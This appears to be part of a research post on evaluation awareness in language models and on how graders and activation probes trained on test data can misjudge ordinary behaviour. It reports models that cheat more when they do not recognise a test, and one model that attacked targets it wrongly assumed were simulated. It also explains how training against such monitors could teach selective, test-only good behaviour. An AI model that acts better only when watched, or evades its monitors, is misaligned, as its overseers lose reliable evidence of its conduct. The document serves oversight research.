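Models now detect when they are being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases in one test. Some models distinguish tests from ordinary prompts internally without writing it down. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple probes on internal activations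 could separate the two kinds of prompt better than chance in all six models examined.

A model may recognize a test without behaving differently in it. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) uses the term *evaluation invariance* for behaving the same way whether or not the model thinks it is being tested, and argues that Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 gives little information about the size or direction of any difference in behavior.

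The evidence on behavior is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which compliance rates differed by more than one percentage point between the two conditions for only 5 of 25 models, and another in which stating that a test was under way had little effect on what models did. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) examined 37 open models and found that describing a request as hypothetical lowered firm refusals by 5.8 percentage points. Models that were better at detecting tests tended to be less resistant to this kind of framing (a correlation of −0.79). But that was the only statistically significant link among the 15 tested between measures of test awareness, so no single measure is a good guide to how a model will behave in ordinary use.

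*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a much larger change. Claude Fable 5.2, a model closely related to Mythos 5.2, was placed in a programming environment that made it easy to cheat. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line explaining that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. The same line lowered the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work tentative, and it covers one environment. Telling a model that it is being tested also differs from letting it guess, since the model may treat the line as a hint about what the user wants.

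A test can make a model look more dangerous than it is, as well as safer. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave badly in a test because it has concluded that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found something similar after a security incident during AISI's own testing. The model often reasoned, without good grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated.

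### Graders trained on tests and on ordinary use

If all of a grader's training answers come from tests that the model can recognize, and the model behaves differently elsewhere, the grader will have to judge behavior that wasn't in its training data. Varying the subjects, lengths and types of error won't fix this as long as every example still looks like a test. In terms of domain randomization, the test setting is a factor that has stayed fixed.

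Even a grader that works equally well in both settings could mislead its developer. Suppose it catches 90% of cheating, and the model cheats on 7% of tasks when it recognizes a test and 34% when it doesn't, as in peralice's experiment. The developer will expect undetected cheating on 0.7% of tasks, but the true figure will be 3.4%. If the model also cheats in ways that it avoids during tests, the grader may catch less than 90% of that cheating, which would push the true figure above 3.4%.

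Training the model against such a grader could widen the difference. The grader penalizes cheating only in recognizable tests, so the model could earn the same reward by cheating less in general or by cheating less only when it recognizes a test. The evidence above doesn't settle whether models learn the second rule this way, so experiments would have to test it.

A probe has a further weakness because it reads the model's internal activations. If most of its examples of bad behavior come from tests and most of its examples of good behavior come from ordinary use, it can score well by detecting tests rather than bad behavior. The developer should include good and bad behavior from both settings, in similar proportions.

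Developers can train graders on answers the model wrote for real users as well as on tests, if they collect the answers with suitable permission and privacy protections and have experts label them afterward. These answers serve the same purpose as recordings from a real robot. There was no test for the model to recognize when it wrote them, so the grader would at least have been trained on examples of the model's ordinary behavior.

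Developers can also use them to make better tests. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the model Beam remarked that it was in a test about as often on most of the safety tests as on prompts from ordinary use. This suggests that tests don't have to be obvious, although the report notes that a model can recognize a test without mentioning it.

The reply is weaker for rare mistakes than for common ones, such as false citations or claims that a program works when it doesn't. If a model seriously deceives its user in one answer out of 10,000, a random sample of 10,000 answers has only a 63% chance of including an example, and experts would have to read all of them carefully to find it. A developer could use the grader to pick out suspicious answers first, but this would mainly find the kinds of deception that the grader already detects. Experts should therefore also label some answers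 chosen at random.

Hard answers are also no easier to check when they come from ordinary use. If experts can't tell whether a research plan is sound, they can't label it correctly, even when a real user asked for it. Some of the situations that matter most, such as a chance to disable the monitoring, may never occur in ordinary use until the model can do real harm. A developer has to create those situations, and a capable model may recognize that they are artificial.
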